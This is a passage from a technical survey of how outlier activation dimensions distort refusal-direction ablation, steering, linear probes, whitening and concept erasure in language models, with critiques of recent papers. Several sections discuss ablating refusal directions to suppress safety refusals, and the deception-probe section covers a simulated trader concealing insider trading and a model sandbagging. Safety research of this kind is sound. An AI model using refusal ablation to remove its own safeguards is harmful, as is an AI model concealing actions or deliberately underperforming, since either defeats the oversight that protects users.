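The mask wouldn't protect the edit from outlier dimensions, because it keeps the largest coordinates first. With 4,096 dimensions, the 95% mask would drop coordinates smaller than about 0.009, so a component of 0.05 in an outlier dimension would stay and still contribute its constant of 50. To see whether an outlier distorts an ablation, a researcher can check r̂ᵢμᵢ, each coordinate of the direction multiplied by the average activation in that dimension. If one of these products is much larger than the gap between harmful and harmless requests,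 the edit is mostly a constant.

Ablation can make a model much less accurate. When Siu and colleagues applied the full edit to Phi-4-Mini, changing the output of every component (each attention or feed-forward network) up to the point where they measured the direction, accuracy fell by 22.4 points on MMLU and 28.1 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A masked edit of 38% of those components lowered accuracy by only 2.0 and 1.4 points, yet kept 93% of the effect on refusal. In the other three models, the full edit lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points on either test.

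Siu and colleagues think that the full edit also removed something Phi-4-Mini needs for general tasks. That could include an outlier, for instance if the full edit disturbed a network that creates massive activations and the smaller edit did not. The mask is a less likely reason for the improvement because it keeps the one unusually large coordinate. Also, the edit in this test calculated the dot product from all dimensions and used the mask only to limit which ones it changed, so an outlier could still set the strength of the edit even if the mask excluded it. Testing the mask and the choice of components separately would show which of them preserved accuracy.

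### Which dimensions later layers respond to

Cheng and colleagues' study of refusal vectors provides the random comparison missing here, though for addition instead of ablation. An added vector has the same size whatever the activation, so a large activation can't inflate it as it can inflate a projection. Cheng and colleagues set some of the vector's coordinates to zero and measured how well the rest steered three models, averaging over three ways of obtaining the vector.

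Steering kept most of its effect with up to about 40% of the coordinates dropped at random, or up to about 80% dropped smallest first. Both limits leave a similar share of the vector's squared length. Dropping 40% at random leaves about 60%, and keeping the largest 20% of a Gaussian vector's coordinates leaves about 65%. So the effect seems to depend mainly on how much of the squared length remains, and much less on which dimensions hold it. The comparison is approximate because the tested vectors need not be Gaussian.

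Cheng and colleagues found that 4 to 15% of the dimensions can be enough, which suggests real sparsity. They chose these dimensions by gradient, which measures how strongly a small change in each one affects the model's choice between refusing and complying. In Llama 3.2 3B, a difference-in-means vector reduced to nine of its 3,072 coordinates lost about 5% of its success on held-out harmful requests. The nine largest coordinates of a Gaussian vector that size would hold about 3% of its squared length, so these nine must either be exceptionally large or have an exceptionally strong influence on later layers.

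The difference between harmful and harmless requests can therefore be spread over thousands of dimensions while later layers respond mostly to a few. Siu and colleagues selected coordinates by size, which can't reveal this. Cheng and colleagues also found that the dimensions kept for the three kinds of vector overlapped far more than chance would predict, although the full vectors had cosines of only 0.10 to 0.42 with one another. Some overlap is expected, because all three vectors act on the same later layers and so should have similar gradients.

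We do not know whether the nine dimensions include any outliers. Models often learn small normalisation weights for outlier dimensions, which would give those dimensions small gradients, so the most influential dimensions may well be ordinary. Comparing the nine with a list of outlier dimensions would answer the question.

### One direction can use every dimension

When other researchers ask how many "dimensions" refusal needs, they are counting directions. A single direction can have non-zero coordinates in all 4,096 dimensions of the residual stream, so refusal can be "one-dimensional" in their sense and still use half of those dimensions.

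In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested sets of one, two, three and five directions in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. A set had to cause refusal when added and suppress it when ablated, while the text stayed coherent. For refusals that come from safety training, one direction was enough and more helped little. Different methods also produced different directions that worked about equally well, so a successful ablation doesn't identify a unique refusal direction.

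Instructed refusals, in which a model refuses a harmless request because it was told to, were harder to remove. Ablating up to five directions had little effect in Llama. Ablation did change Qwen's answers, but the text became less coherent with three or more directions. Directions that suppressed safety refusals also had little effect on instructed ones. A result about "the refusal direction" may therefore apply only to the kind of refusal used to compute that direction.

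Outliers could affect these counts through the way Wang and colleagues found their directions. They summarised the differences between pairs of activations with three methods: clustering, principal component analysis (PCA) and singular value decomposition (SVD). Clustering with a single cluster gives the ordinary difference in means. PCA first subtracts the average difference, which removes the refusal direction unless the differences also vary along it. SVD keeps the average. Consistent with this, clustering and SVD worked on safety refusals in Llama and PCA did not, though all three worked in Qwen.

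SVD worked in both models, so probably neither had an outlier dimension with very high variance at the tokens that Wang and colleagues used. Suppose the average difference has a length of 5 and one dimension has a standard deviation of 100 within each set of requests. If the requests are paired independently, that dimension contributes about 2 × 100² = 20,000 to the average squared difference, while the refusal direction contributes 5² = 25. The first SVD direction would then be almost exactly the outlier dimension, and ablating it would be unlikely to control refusal.

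Removing several directions increases the risk, because one of the later ones may be mostly an outlier dimension, and removing it nearly sets that dimension to zero. This could explain some of Qwen's incoherent text. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra directions overlap with general abilities, but they did not examine individual dimensions.

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) counts directions by variance instead. It reports that capturing 80% of the variance takes substantially more principal components for mistaken refusals of harmless requests than for refusals of harmful ones, and infers that ablating a few directions may miss the over-refusal signal. An outlier dimension with high variance can distort this count by accounting for most of the 80% by itself. The lower count for harmful requests could therefore mean that their refusal signal is simpler, or only that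 an outlier varies more among them. Repeating the count after standardising each dimension would help distinguish these explanations.

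## Training linear probes on activations with outliers: word features and deception

A linear probe reads a model's activations without changing them, so unlike ablation and steering, it can't damage the model. An outlier dimension can still make the probe miss information that the activations contain. Whether this happens depends mostly on how researchers fit the probe.

### Why scale matters only with a penalty

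If every value in one dimension becomes 100 times larger, dividing that dimension's weight by 100 leaves the probe's score (its weighted sum) unchanged for every text. Without a penalty on the weights, the fit depends only on the scores, so the best probe makes the same predictions at either scale.

Most probes are trained with a penalty, usually λ times the sum of the squared weights, because an activation has thousands of dimensions and there may be only a few hundred labelled texts. Strong penalties often work best. *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026) tested probes that check the actions of AI agents managing computer networks, and the high-dimensional probes kept improving as the penalty rose 80-fold.

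A weight 100 times smaller has a squared penalty 10,000 times lower, so a penalised fit favours the larger dimension even if it is no more informative. Suppose two dimensions each equal the label (+1 or −1) plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, but one of them is in units that make its values 100 times larger. With plenty of training texts, ridge regression would give these results:

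| λ per training text | Share of the score from the larger dimension | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 92% |
| 1 | 67% | 91% |
| 100 | 99% | 84% |

In the last row, the smaller dimension contributes almost nothing to the probe's output, so the independent errors in the two dimensions no longer average out. If both dimensions have the same scale, they contribute equally at any penalty, and accuracy stays at 92%.

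An outlier with no information about the label does limited harm, because the fit keeps its weight small. A larger weight would spoil the scores of the training texts. The earlier example had 4,096 dimensions, 1,000 texts per class and one outlier whose standard deviation was 100 times the others'. With a λ of 100 per text, a ridge probe would classify about 96% of new texts correctly, compared with 98.5% without the outlier. Accuracy falls to about 51% only when the penalty is so large that the weights become proportional to the difference in means.

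### What standardising changes, and what it costs

Standardising gives every dimension the same variance, so equal effects on the score have equal penalties. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* standardises a model's 2,560 dimensions for this reason, but it wrongly states that high-variance dimensions dominate the penalty. These dimensions contribute the least to the penalty, which is why they can dominate the score.

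The drawback of standardizing, as with cosine similarity, is that it gives more influence to dimensions that barely vary. A dimension with a standard deviation of 0.01 becomes 100 times larger, and the squared-weight penalty for using it becomes 10,000 times smaller, so the probe can now fit noise in that dimension. *Geometric Stability* (2026) reports a related effect for whitening, which cut a measure of representation stability from 0.98 to 0.50.

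One remedy is a lower limit on the divisor. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) sets this limit at 1% of the largest standard deviation in any dimension, to avoid magnifying tiny numerical errors. That rule would work badly on a language model with a large outlier dimension. If the outlier has a standard deviation of 500, the limit is 5, which may exceed the standard deviation of nearly every ordinary dimension. Those dimensions would then all be divided by 5, so their differences in scale would remain. A limit based on the median standard deviation would avoid this.

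### Slow and unstable training

Ridge regression has an exact solution, but researchers often train probes by gradient descent, where the scale of each dimension matters even without a penalty. The direction with the most variance limits the step size, because larger steps would overshoot. If an outlier has 10,000 times the variance of an ordinary dimension, the ordinary weights need roughly 10,000 times as many steps to settle as the outlier's weight. Stopping early leaves them too small, much as a penalty would. Adam reduces the problem by giving all weights steps of similar size, but a step that suits an ordinary weight is still about 100 times too large for the outlier's weight.

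In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) standardised their activations because the variances differed so much between layers that comparisons might be unreliable. They note that most earlier probe studies used raw activations, and that standardising doesn't change whether a linear boundary can separate two classes. But a penalised or half-trained probe may not find such a boundary even when one exists.

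Image models have the same problem. *DINOv3* (2025), which describes an image model from Meta, reports that outlier dimensions can make features from earlier layers badly conditioned, and applies batch normalisation (a form of standardising) when using intermediate layers. Removing the outlier dimensions barely changed the model's performance.

### Word features in models with and without outliers

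If outliers harm probes, accuracy should be lower in models that have large ones. Li and Subramani trained the same probes on many models, which makes a natural test possible. One probe identifies a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, and the other identifies its lexeme, the base word ("walk" for "walked"). They also counted how many principal components it takes to cover a given share of the variance. These are results for English from the middle of each model:

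| Model | Components for 50% of variance | Components for 90% | Inflection accuracy | Lexeme accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1 | 1 | 97.3% | 73.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1 | 1 | 97.4% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 1 | 95.9% | 61.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8 | 794 | 96.3% | 69.4% |
| BERT-Large | 105 | 527 | 97.8% | 73.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 240 | 2,051 | 97.4% | 79.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 310 | 2,279 | 95.9% | 75.5% |

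In seven models, including chat versions, a single component explains at least 90% of the variance in activations. Linear probes on these models average 96.7% accuracy for inflection and 72.2% for lexemes. Probes on the other nine models with published component counts average 96.8% and 72.8%, so there is no sign that concentrating the variance in one component harms the probes.

The models also differ in size and training data, and lexeme accuracy within the first group ranges from 59% to 87%, so these differences could hide a small effect. Comparing layers within one model removes the differences in size and training data. In GPT-2 XL, it takes 914 components to explain 90% of the variance in the final layer, but inflection accuracy there is 91.5%, lower than in the middle layers. Accuracy also declines towards the end of models without large outliers, so depth is the more likely cause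 of the drop.

However, these probes had almost no penalty, because Li and Subramani set λ to 0.01 in total, not per word. If about 30,000 of the 54,816 English words were in the training set, that λ would matter only in directions with a standard deviation below about 0.0006. The test therefore covers the case where scale should, in theory, make no difference, and a strongly penalised probe could still do worse.

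Li and Subramani also trained small neural networks by gradient descent, which makes them more sensitive to badly scaled inputs. In the last layer of GPT-2 Small, where three components hold 90% of the variance, the network identified 7.5% of lexemes, while the linear probe identified 53.0%. In the middle layer, where a single component holds that much of the variance, the network identified 81.7% and the linear probe 67.1%. Outliers may have contributed to the network's failure in the last layer, but the middle-layer result shows that they don't always cause failure.

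The study's detailed results also fit poorly with its abstract's claim that steering works less well in layers where variance collapses onto a few components. Steering vectors changed the probe's answer 98 to 100% of the time at every depth in most models. The one notable drop was in DeBERTa-v3-Large, which has no such collapse.

### Removing the dominant direction

A more direct test removes the dominant direction and trains the probe again. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, did this while studying sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features. They averaged activations over the first 64 tokens of each text and trained probes on four tasks, covering the sentiment of film and product reviews, news topics and emotions. The probe results below are averages over the four tasks:

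| Model | Variance in the first component, all tokens | Without the first token | Accuracy, full activation | Accuracy without the component | Accuracy from the component alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 38.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 83.9% | 83.9% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 86.4% | 86.4% | 38.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 86.2% | 86.3% | 38.7% |
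| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 39.7% |

In the eight models tested, removing the component changed accuracy by at most 0.17 points. The component alone is almost useless for these tasks, scoring only slightly above the 35% or so expected from random guessing. That small advantage may come from differences in text length.

Delisle and Tan describe standardising the inputs and choosing the penalty by cross-validation, so this result applies to carefully fitted probes. Probes trained on raw inputs with a fixed, strong penalty could behave differently.

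The variance figures also help explain why Llama and Qwen looked so different in Li and Subramani's measurements. When Delisle and Tan ran Llama-3.1-8B without its start marker, the first component held 98.2% of the variance, and still held 91.3% when the first token was left out. Much of the contrast between the models therefore depends on whether the massive activation occurs on a marker, as the positions of the large values had suggested. In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, leaving out the first token barely reduces the first component's share.

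The dominant component does matter for some properties. Delisle and Tan used ridge regression to predict a token's position. Without the component, the share of variation explained (R²) fell from 0.95 to 0.74 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.97 to 0.68 in Gemma-2-9B. This makes sense if the component mostly marks the first token. Removing it helped in one case, raising the R² for Llama's uncertainty about the next token from 0.62 to 0.78, although GPT-2's fell from 0.65 to 0.60.

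A direction that is unnecessary for a probe may still be essential to the model. Replacing the same component with its average while running Qwen2.5-7B raised the model's prediction loss from 2.58 to 8.44.

### Comparing ways to prepare the inputs

*Rethinking Feature Conditioning for Robust Forged Media Detection* (Al-Zyoud and El Saddik, 2026) compares five ways of preparing the same features for a linear probe that detects faked videos. The features come from a small DINOv3 image model. The scores are AUROCs, the probability that the probe ranks a random fake above a random genuine video, so random guessing scores 0.5.

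| Preparation | Familiar kinds of fakes | Unfamiliar kinds | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm with learned weights | 0.784 | 0.684 | 0.687 |
| LayerNorm without them | 0.798 | 0.669 | 0.669 |
| Whitening | 0.777 | 0.664 | 0.549 |
| Standardising | 0.760 | 0.654 | 0.663 |
| Scaling each vector to length 1 | 0.705 | 0.623 | 0.609 |

Standardising was never the best method here, but most of the gaps are small. On familiar fakes, the 95% confidence intervals for standardising and the best method overlap widely (0.695 to 0.813 and 0.737 to 0.847). In a larger DINOv3 model, whitening came first in three of four tests, so the ranking differs even between related models. The comparison didn't include raw inputs, so it can't show whether standardising is better than doing nothing.

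In *What Linear Probes Miss* (2026), standardising features raised average accuracy by 2.8 points and helped in 89% of layers. But its probes take a network's weights as input rather than its activations, and the paper standardised features within each sample rather than across samples, so these results are only loosely relevant to language models with outliers.

### Deception probes on new kinds of deception

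Safety researchers want probes that detect deception in situations unlike the training examples. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on role-playing scenarios in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could answer honestly or deceptively. They tested the probes on three other datasets. Two involve a simulated trader who acts on inside information and conceals it, first in a report and then when questioned. The third involves sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly on a test.

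The probe on the full activation reached an AUROC of 0.874 when the trader was questioned, but only 0.706 on the trading reports and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained on labelled examples from each test dataset scored between 0.87 and 0.95 using just the first 100 principal components of the role-playing activations, so those components did contain the relevant information.

Yoo and Skapars next looked for a smaller set of components that would transfer. They used a greedy search that, at each step, added the component that most improved the result on the new dataset. It selected 8 to 15 components. The probe's weights still came from the role-playing data, but the search used labels from the new dataset, so its scores are an upper bound and the search is not a usable method.

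Yoo and Skapars chose components without those labels by giving a language model the eight texts with the highest values for each component and the eight with the lowest. The language model described the contrast between the two sets and rated from 1 to 10 how well it should generalise. No component scored above 6, and they kept the 19 that scored 6 in two separate runs.

| Test dataset | Full activation | 19 components chosen by description | Greedy search | Share of the gap closed |
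|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 | 78% |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 | 25% |

The full probe already did well on the dataset in which the trader was questioned, and most ways of choosing components gave similar results there. On the other two datasets, the 19 components with the most variance did much worse than the 19 chosen by description. Choosing the components with the largest weights in the role-playing probe didn't help either, which suggests that the probe had relied on features specific to the role-playing scenarios.

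So a component's variance is a poor predictor of whether it will transfer. Keeping only the top components could therefore leave out useful ones, but some of the top components may also be useful, so this doesn't justify discarding them. The study did not test removing only the top few.

Yoo and Skapars's analysis also did not isolate outlier dimensions. They standardised all 4,096 dimensions before computing the components, so a large component must come from many correlated dimensions rather than one outlier. They also averaged only over the tokens of the model's reply, which excludes the start marker, where Llama's largest values occur. The probe transferred poorly even though both steps limited the effect of outliers, so correcting for outliers would not be enough to make a deception probe reliable.

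Standardising can cause problems on new data. Yoo and Skapars rescaled the test activations with the averages and standard deviations of the role-playing data, as a deployed probe would have to. If a dimension had a standard deviation of 0.01 in training and its average shifts by 0.05 in a new setting, the probe's input shifts by five standard deviations in that dimension. A shift that affects every reply equally doesn't change the AUROC, which depends only on ranking, but it can push honest replies over a fixed alarm threshold.

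### Turning a probe into a steering vector

Some researchers reuse a probe's weights as a steering vector, and *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* saves the standardising statistics for this purpose. There are two ways to convert the weights back to the original units, and they can give very different vectors. Let uᵢ be the weight for a standardised dimension and σᵢ that dimension's standard deviation. A weight of uᵢ/σᵢ gives the same score from raw activations, while adding uᵢσᵢ to a raw activation moves it by uᵢ standard deviations.

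Suppose u is 0.1 in both an ordinary dimension with a standard deviation of 1 and an outlier dimension with a standard deviation of 100. Dividing u by the standard deviations gives 0.1 and 0.001, while multiplying by them gives 0.1 and 10, so the outlier's entry differs 10,000-fold between the two vectors. The first vector raises the probe's score the most for a given length. The second raises it the most for a given distance in standardised units, but most of its length is in the outlier dimension. Because both vectors come from the same probe, high probe accuracy doesn't show which will steer the model better.

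## Whitening a steering or safety direction

Whitening rescales dimensions and corrects for correlations between them, so it raises a more general version of the choice between dividing and multiplying a probe's weights by standard deviations. It is in theory the most complete remedy for outlier dimensions, but it requires estimating how every dimension varies with every other, and steering studies often have too few activations to do that.

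### The transform and the ridge term

Let μ be the average activation and Σ the covariance matrix, with each dimension's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of dimensions elsewhere. Whitening computes

z = Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ)

This divides the centred activation by its standard deviation along each principal component, so every direction ends up with a variance of 1.

Take two dimensions that each have a variance of 50.5 and a covariance of 49.5, a correlation of 0.98. They nearly always rise and fall together, so the variance is 100 along the direction (1, 1) and only 1 along (1, −1). Standardising would divide both dimensions by the same number and leave this imbalance in place. Whitening computes

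z₁ = 0.55x₁ − 0.45x₂

z₂ = −0.45x₁ + 0.55x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are the centred values. An activation that is 10 above average in both dimensions becomes (1, 1), while one at (1, −1) stays where it is.

If the sample has no variance in some direction, whitening would divide by zero. Researchers therefore add a small number λ, the ridge term, to the variance in every direction, replacing Σ with Σ + λI. Whitening then divides the component along a direction with variance s by √(s + λ).

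### One direction for reading, another for writing

Suppose that texts with some concept have activations that are on average 4 higher in the first dimension and 2 higher in the second, so the difference in means is δ = (4, 2). Let Σ be the covariance within each class. A probe with weights w separates the two averages by wᵀδ, and its scores within a class have a variance of wᵀΣw. The best linear probe makes this ratio as large as possible:

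(wᵀδ)² / (wᵀΣw)

Writing w as Σ^(−1/2)u turns the ratio into (uᵀΣ^(−1/2)δ)² / (uᵀu), which is largest when u points the same way as Σ^(−1/2)δ. The best weights are therefore

w = Σ⁻¹δ

This is linear discriminant analysis. In the example, w is (1.03, −0.97), which is very different from δ. The probe subtracts the second dimension to cancel the variation that it shares with the first, so the negative weight doesn't mean that the concept lowers the second dimension.

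| | δ | Σ⁻¹δ |
|---|---|---|
| Texts classified correctly (bell-curve values) | 59% | 77% |
| Change from adding the vector at length 4.47 | (+4, +2) | (+3.3, −3.1) |
| Size of that change in standard deviations | 1.5 | 4.5 |

Σ⁻¹δ is better for detecting the concept, but adding δ moves the average activation without the concept to the average with it. Adding Σ⁻¹δ, scaled to the same length, separates the values of two dimensions that almost always move together. Fewer than one activation in 100,000 lies that far out in this direction, so later layers have had almost no training on such inputs.

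Adding a smaller multiple of Σ⁻¹δ is less risky. At a length of only 1.54, it raises the probe's score as much as δ does and moves the activation by about 1.5 standard deviations. In general, of all the vectors that raise the score by a given amount, the one along Σ⁻¹δ is the shortest, and the one along δ moves the activation by the fewest standard deviations.

But later layers don't use the researcher's probe, and nobody knows exactly which weights they do use. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, argues in a blog post that edits along δ are "worst-case optimal" for this kind of problem. Adding δ is safe because it raises every linear score that is higher on average for texts with the concept, since the weights of any such score have a positive dot product with δ. Adding a vector in any other direction lowers at least one such score. In the example, adding Σ⁻¹δ would have the same effect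 as weakening the concept on a layer that responds only to the second dimension.

Braun points out that the two directions coincide when both classes have equal variance in every direction and no correlations. In *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that they coincide exactly when δ lies along a principal component of the within-class variation. They also prove that the cosine between the two is at least 1/κ, where κ is the largest variance divided by the smallest. This bound is weak when there is an outlier dimension. If the outlier's variance is 10,000 times that of an ordinary dimension, the bound is 0.0001.

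Whitening is easiest when the outlier dimension is unrelated to the concept and uncorrelated with the other dimensions. In the earlier example with 1,000 texts per class, multiplying the steering vector by the true Σ⁻¹ divides the error in its outlier dimension by 10,000 and leaves the ordinary dimensions unchanged, which restores the cosine with the true vector to 0.87. Correlations between dimensions and the need to estimate Σ make whitening harder.

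### Steering with the discriminant direction

Pham and colleagues compared the two directions for weakening refusal in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-27B. When they added the vector, δ worked better than Σ⁻¹δ in both models, slightly in Qwen and clearly in Gemma. The gap was much wider for directional ablation, where δ removed most refusals and Σ⁻¹δ had almost no effect. (Their own method, HiDRA, maps activations into a larger space at random, adds a difference in means there and maps the result back.)

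Ablating Σ⁻¹δ fails because it removes only the part of δ that lies along Σ⁻¹δ. In the two-dimensional example, the cosine between the two directions is 0.34, so ablating Σ⁻¹δ leaves 88% of the squared difference between the class averages, while ablating δ removes all of it.

Pham and colleagues instead suspect that too few samples caused the result. Their main experiments use 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, which can vary within their classes in at most 254 directions, while Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 dimensions. With the study's ridge of 0.0001, each of the other 3,330 directions gets a weight of 10,000, so the discriminant direction consists almost entirely of the part of δ in those directions. It would separate the training prompts perfectly, but only by overfitting, since prompts within each class don't vary along it. Both explanations predict the observed result, and distinguishing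 them would require repeating the experiment with many thousands of prompts.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search for Truth from Reasoning*, reached the opposite result. They blame outlier dimensions for the weakness of the plain mean difference δ, and steer with Σ⁻¹δ to keep a model's reasoning on track. When they replaced Σ⁻¹δ with δ in Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 72.6% on MATH500 and from 47.5% to 42.5% on AMC23. The AMC23 drop is only two questions out of 40, but accuracy fell on all five maths and coding tests.

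Two features of this method may explain the disagreement. First, it edits the outputs of individual attention heads, which typically have around 100 dimensions, so their covariance is much easier to estimate than that of the whole residual stream. Second, it also uses the direction to decide when to steer. Before each edit, it projects the activation onto Σ⁻¹δ and steers only if the result is lower than is typical of correct reasoning. When δ was used for this check instead, correct reasoning received 39% as much steering as incorrect reasoning. The gain could therefore come entirely from better detection. Wang and colleagues did not test detecting with Σ⁻¹δ and steering with δ.

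Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, compared steering vectors from three sources: the difference in means, the weights of a logistic regression probe, and a recursive feature machine (a non-linear classifier whose most influential direction becomes the vector). They tested each vector at a fixed strength and at a strength that the method learns to adjust to each activation. These are average scores over 11 tasks and four models:

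| Vector | Fixed strength | Learned strength |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 66.6% | 76.4% |
| Logistic regression | 68.0% | 76.1% |
| Recursive feature machine | 66.2% | 79.3% |
| Random | 28.8% | 61.9% |

At a fixed strength, the three vectors are practically tied, since differences of a point or two mean little with 50 test prompts per task. The comparison also tests whitening only indirectly. Logistic regression would recover Σ⁻¹δ given unlimited data and normally distributed classes with equal covariance, but these probes had at most 200 labelled prompts each. A penalty on the weights would also have pulled the result back towards δ.

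Hsu and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence that the directions that detect a concept differ from those that steer a model. They used two fine-tuning methods, LoRA and ReFT, each of which learned a single direction per layer. Averaged over ten tasks, both methods beat fixed-strength steering by about nine points. But when the learned directions were used to detect the same concepts, accuracy averaged 68 to 74% across layers, barely above the 66 to 68% for random directions. The recursive feature machine's directions reached 93 to 97%. A direction that steers well can therefore be poor at detection, although LoRA and ReFT also learn how strongly to apply the direction, which helps them steer.

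### LEACE reads with one direction and writes with the other

Erasing a concept means editing activations so that no linear probe can predict it better than a constant guess. For a concept that is either present or absent, this requires equal averages for the two classes. *LEACE* (2023) derives an edit that achieves this without needing to know which texts contain the concept:

h′ = h − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ)

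The formula whitens the activation, uses the projection P to pick out the part related to the concept, converts that part back to the original units and subtracts it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) explains that P covers at most one whitened direction for a concept of this kind, and that no other affine edit that erases the concept changes activations less in mean squared distance.

That one direction is Σ^(−1/2)δ, which simplifies the formula to

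h′ = h − [ δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ ] δ

LEACE therefore measures the concept with Σ⁻¹δ and moves the activation along δ. Here Σ is the covariance over all texts, which gives the same reading direction as the covariance within classes. The activation that is 10 above average in both dimensions is that high mostly for reasons unrelated to the concept, and LEACE moves it by 1.2. Affine concept editing, which uses δ both to measure the concept and to move the activation, would move it by 13.4 if it measured from μ, as LEACE does.

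This also solves the problem that a variable outlier caused for affine editing of refusal. There, the direction had a component of 0.05 in the outlier dimension, so a rise of 100 in that dimension changed the edit by 5. The same rise changes LEACE's edit by about 0.0005 if the outlier has a standard deviation of 100, the ordinary dimensions have a standard deviation of 1, and no dimensions are correlated. LEACE's edit is also the smallest under every inner product, so it doesn't matter whether distances count the outlier in original or standardised units.

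If the researcher knows whether each text has the concept, erasure doesn't require whitening at all. A second post by EleutherAI derives the formula for this case, called oracle LEACE. For a concept that is present or absent, it becomes

h′ = h − (c − p)δ

where c is 1 for texts with the concept and 0 for the others, and p is the share of texts that have it. If that share is half, the edit in the example moves texts with the concept by (−2, −1) and the rest by (+2, +1).

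Equal averages don't remove every trace of a concept. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that a linear score can still rank texts with the concept differently from those without it. For example, if texts with the concept score −1, −1 and 2 and the others all score 0, both averages are 0, but a text without the concept outranks one with it two times out of three. The concept can also remain readable within a subgroup. If it raises a score by 1 in questions and lowers it by 1 in statements, and the two are equally common, the overall difference is zero and LEACE removes nothing. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes erasure over all texts from erasure within each category of a task. It also describes SPLINCE, a variant that erases the concept while preserving the covariance between activations and the labels of a chosen task.

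One possible reason LEACE did poorly in Marshall and colleagues' preliminary tests on refusal is that the sample was too small. With fewer activations than dimensions, the reading part of the formula can fit the training labels exactly, so the erasure looks perfect on the training texts but edits new texts unpredictably.

### A whitened cosine from 600 activations

Whitening can also be used to compare two directions. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies why training on harmless reasoning examples can make a model less safe. After training on 10,000 such examples, Qwen2.5-3B complied with 20.3% of harmful requests, up from 10.0%, and Qwen2.5-7B with 25.3%, up from 13.3%.

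They suspected that better reasoning moves activations away from refusal. For each layer they computed a safety direction S, the average activation after refusals minus the average after compliant replies to the same 520 harmful requests. A reasoning direction R came from correct minus incorrect solutions to maths and science problems. They compared the two by whitened cosine, which is the ordinary cosine between Σ^(−1/2)R and Σ^(−1/2)S:

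cos_w(R, S) = RᵀΣ⁻¹S / √( RᵀΣ⁻¹R × SᵀΣ⁻¹S )

The result was negative from layer 10 onwards in the smaller model and from layer 4 onwards in the larger one, with an average magnitude of about 0.13. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as a small but systematic conflict between reasoning and safety.

The covariance came from 600 activations, one for each of 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. These can vary in at most 599 directions. The models have 2,048 and 3,584 dimensions, so at least 1,449 directions in the smaller model (71%) and 2,985 in the larger one (83%) have no measured variance. With a ridge of 0.001, Σ⁻¹ gives each of those directions a weight of 1,000, against about 1 for a direction with a variance of 1. If 1% of a vector's squared length lies in unmeasured directions and the measured ones have a variance of 1, that 1% becomes 91% of the squared length after whitening.

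The ridge can therefore determine even the sign of the cosine after whitening. Suppose two vectors each have 99% of their squared length in measured directions, where their cosine is +0.5, and 1% in unmeasured directions, where it is −0.5. Their cosine before whitening is +0.49.

| Ridge | Weight of unmeasured directions | Whitened cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.48 |
| 0.1 | 10 | +0.40 |
| 0.01 | 100 | about 0 |
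| 0.001 | 1,000 | −0.41 |

Zhu and colleagues report no results for other ridge values and no unwhitened cosine, so readers can't tell whether this happened. They report that the matrix's condition number (its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest) stays below 400,000, which they say ensures numerical stability. A computer can then invert the matrix accurately, but the estimate may still be unreliable. Under that bound, an unmeasured direction could count up to 400,000 times as much as the most variable one.

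The negative values are unlikely to be random noise. Two random vectors in 2,985 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, and the larger model's values reach −0.75 in its last layers. But they could come from something other than reasoning and safety. The 600 reference activations come from the ends of prompts, while R and S come from the ends of replies, so features that distinguish one reply from another may hardly vary in the reference sample and get the full weight of 1,000. The correct solutions come from reference answers and the incorrect ones from the model itself, so R partly separates other people's writing from the model's. The refusals all use the same stock apology. If that apology looks more like the model's own writing than a compliant reply does, R and S would point in opposite directions because of style.

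Having both harmful and harmless prompts in the reference sample also distorts the whitening. The difference between the two groups adds variance along the harmfulness direction, so whitening shrinks that direction, which may overlap with S.

None of this affects the remedy that Zhu and colleagues propose, because it doesn't use whitening. Their safety-direction penalty adds a term to the training loss:

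loss = usual loss + 0.5 × average over chosen layers of ((h_new − h_old) · Ŝ)²

Here Ŝ is the plain difference in means scaled to length 1, and h_old is the activation before the reasoning training. With the penalty, compliance with harmful requests fell to about its starting level in both models, 10.0% in the smaller and 11.3% in the larger. Scores on reasoning tests were mixed but mostly close to those of the original models.

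The whitened cosine was also a poor guide to which layers to penalise. In the larger model, penalising layers 15 to 19 worked, although the cosine there was only −0.07 to −0.21. Extending the penalty to layers 20 to 23, where the cosine was −0.31 to −0.42, raised compliance with harmful requests back to 19.3%. Zhu and colleagues had chosen the original layers by comparing how much training changes activations on harmful and harmless prompts.

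### Getting a usable covariance

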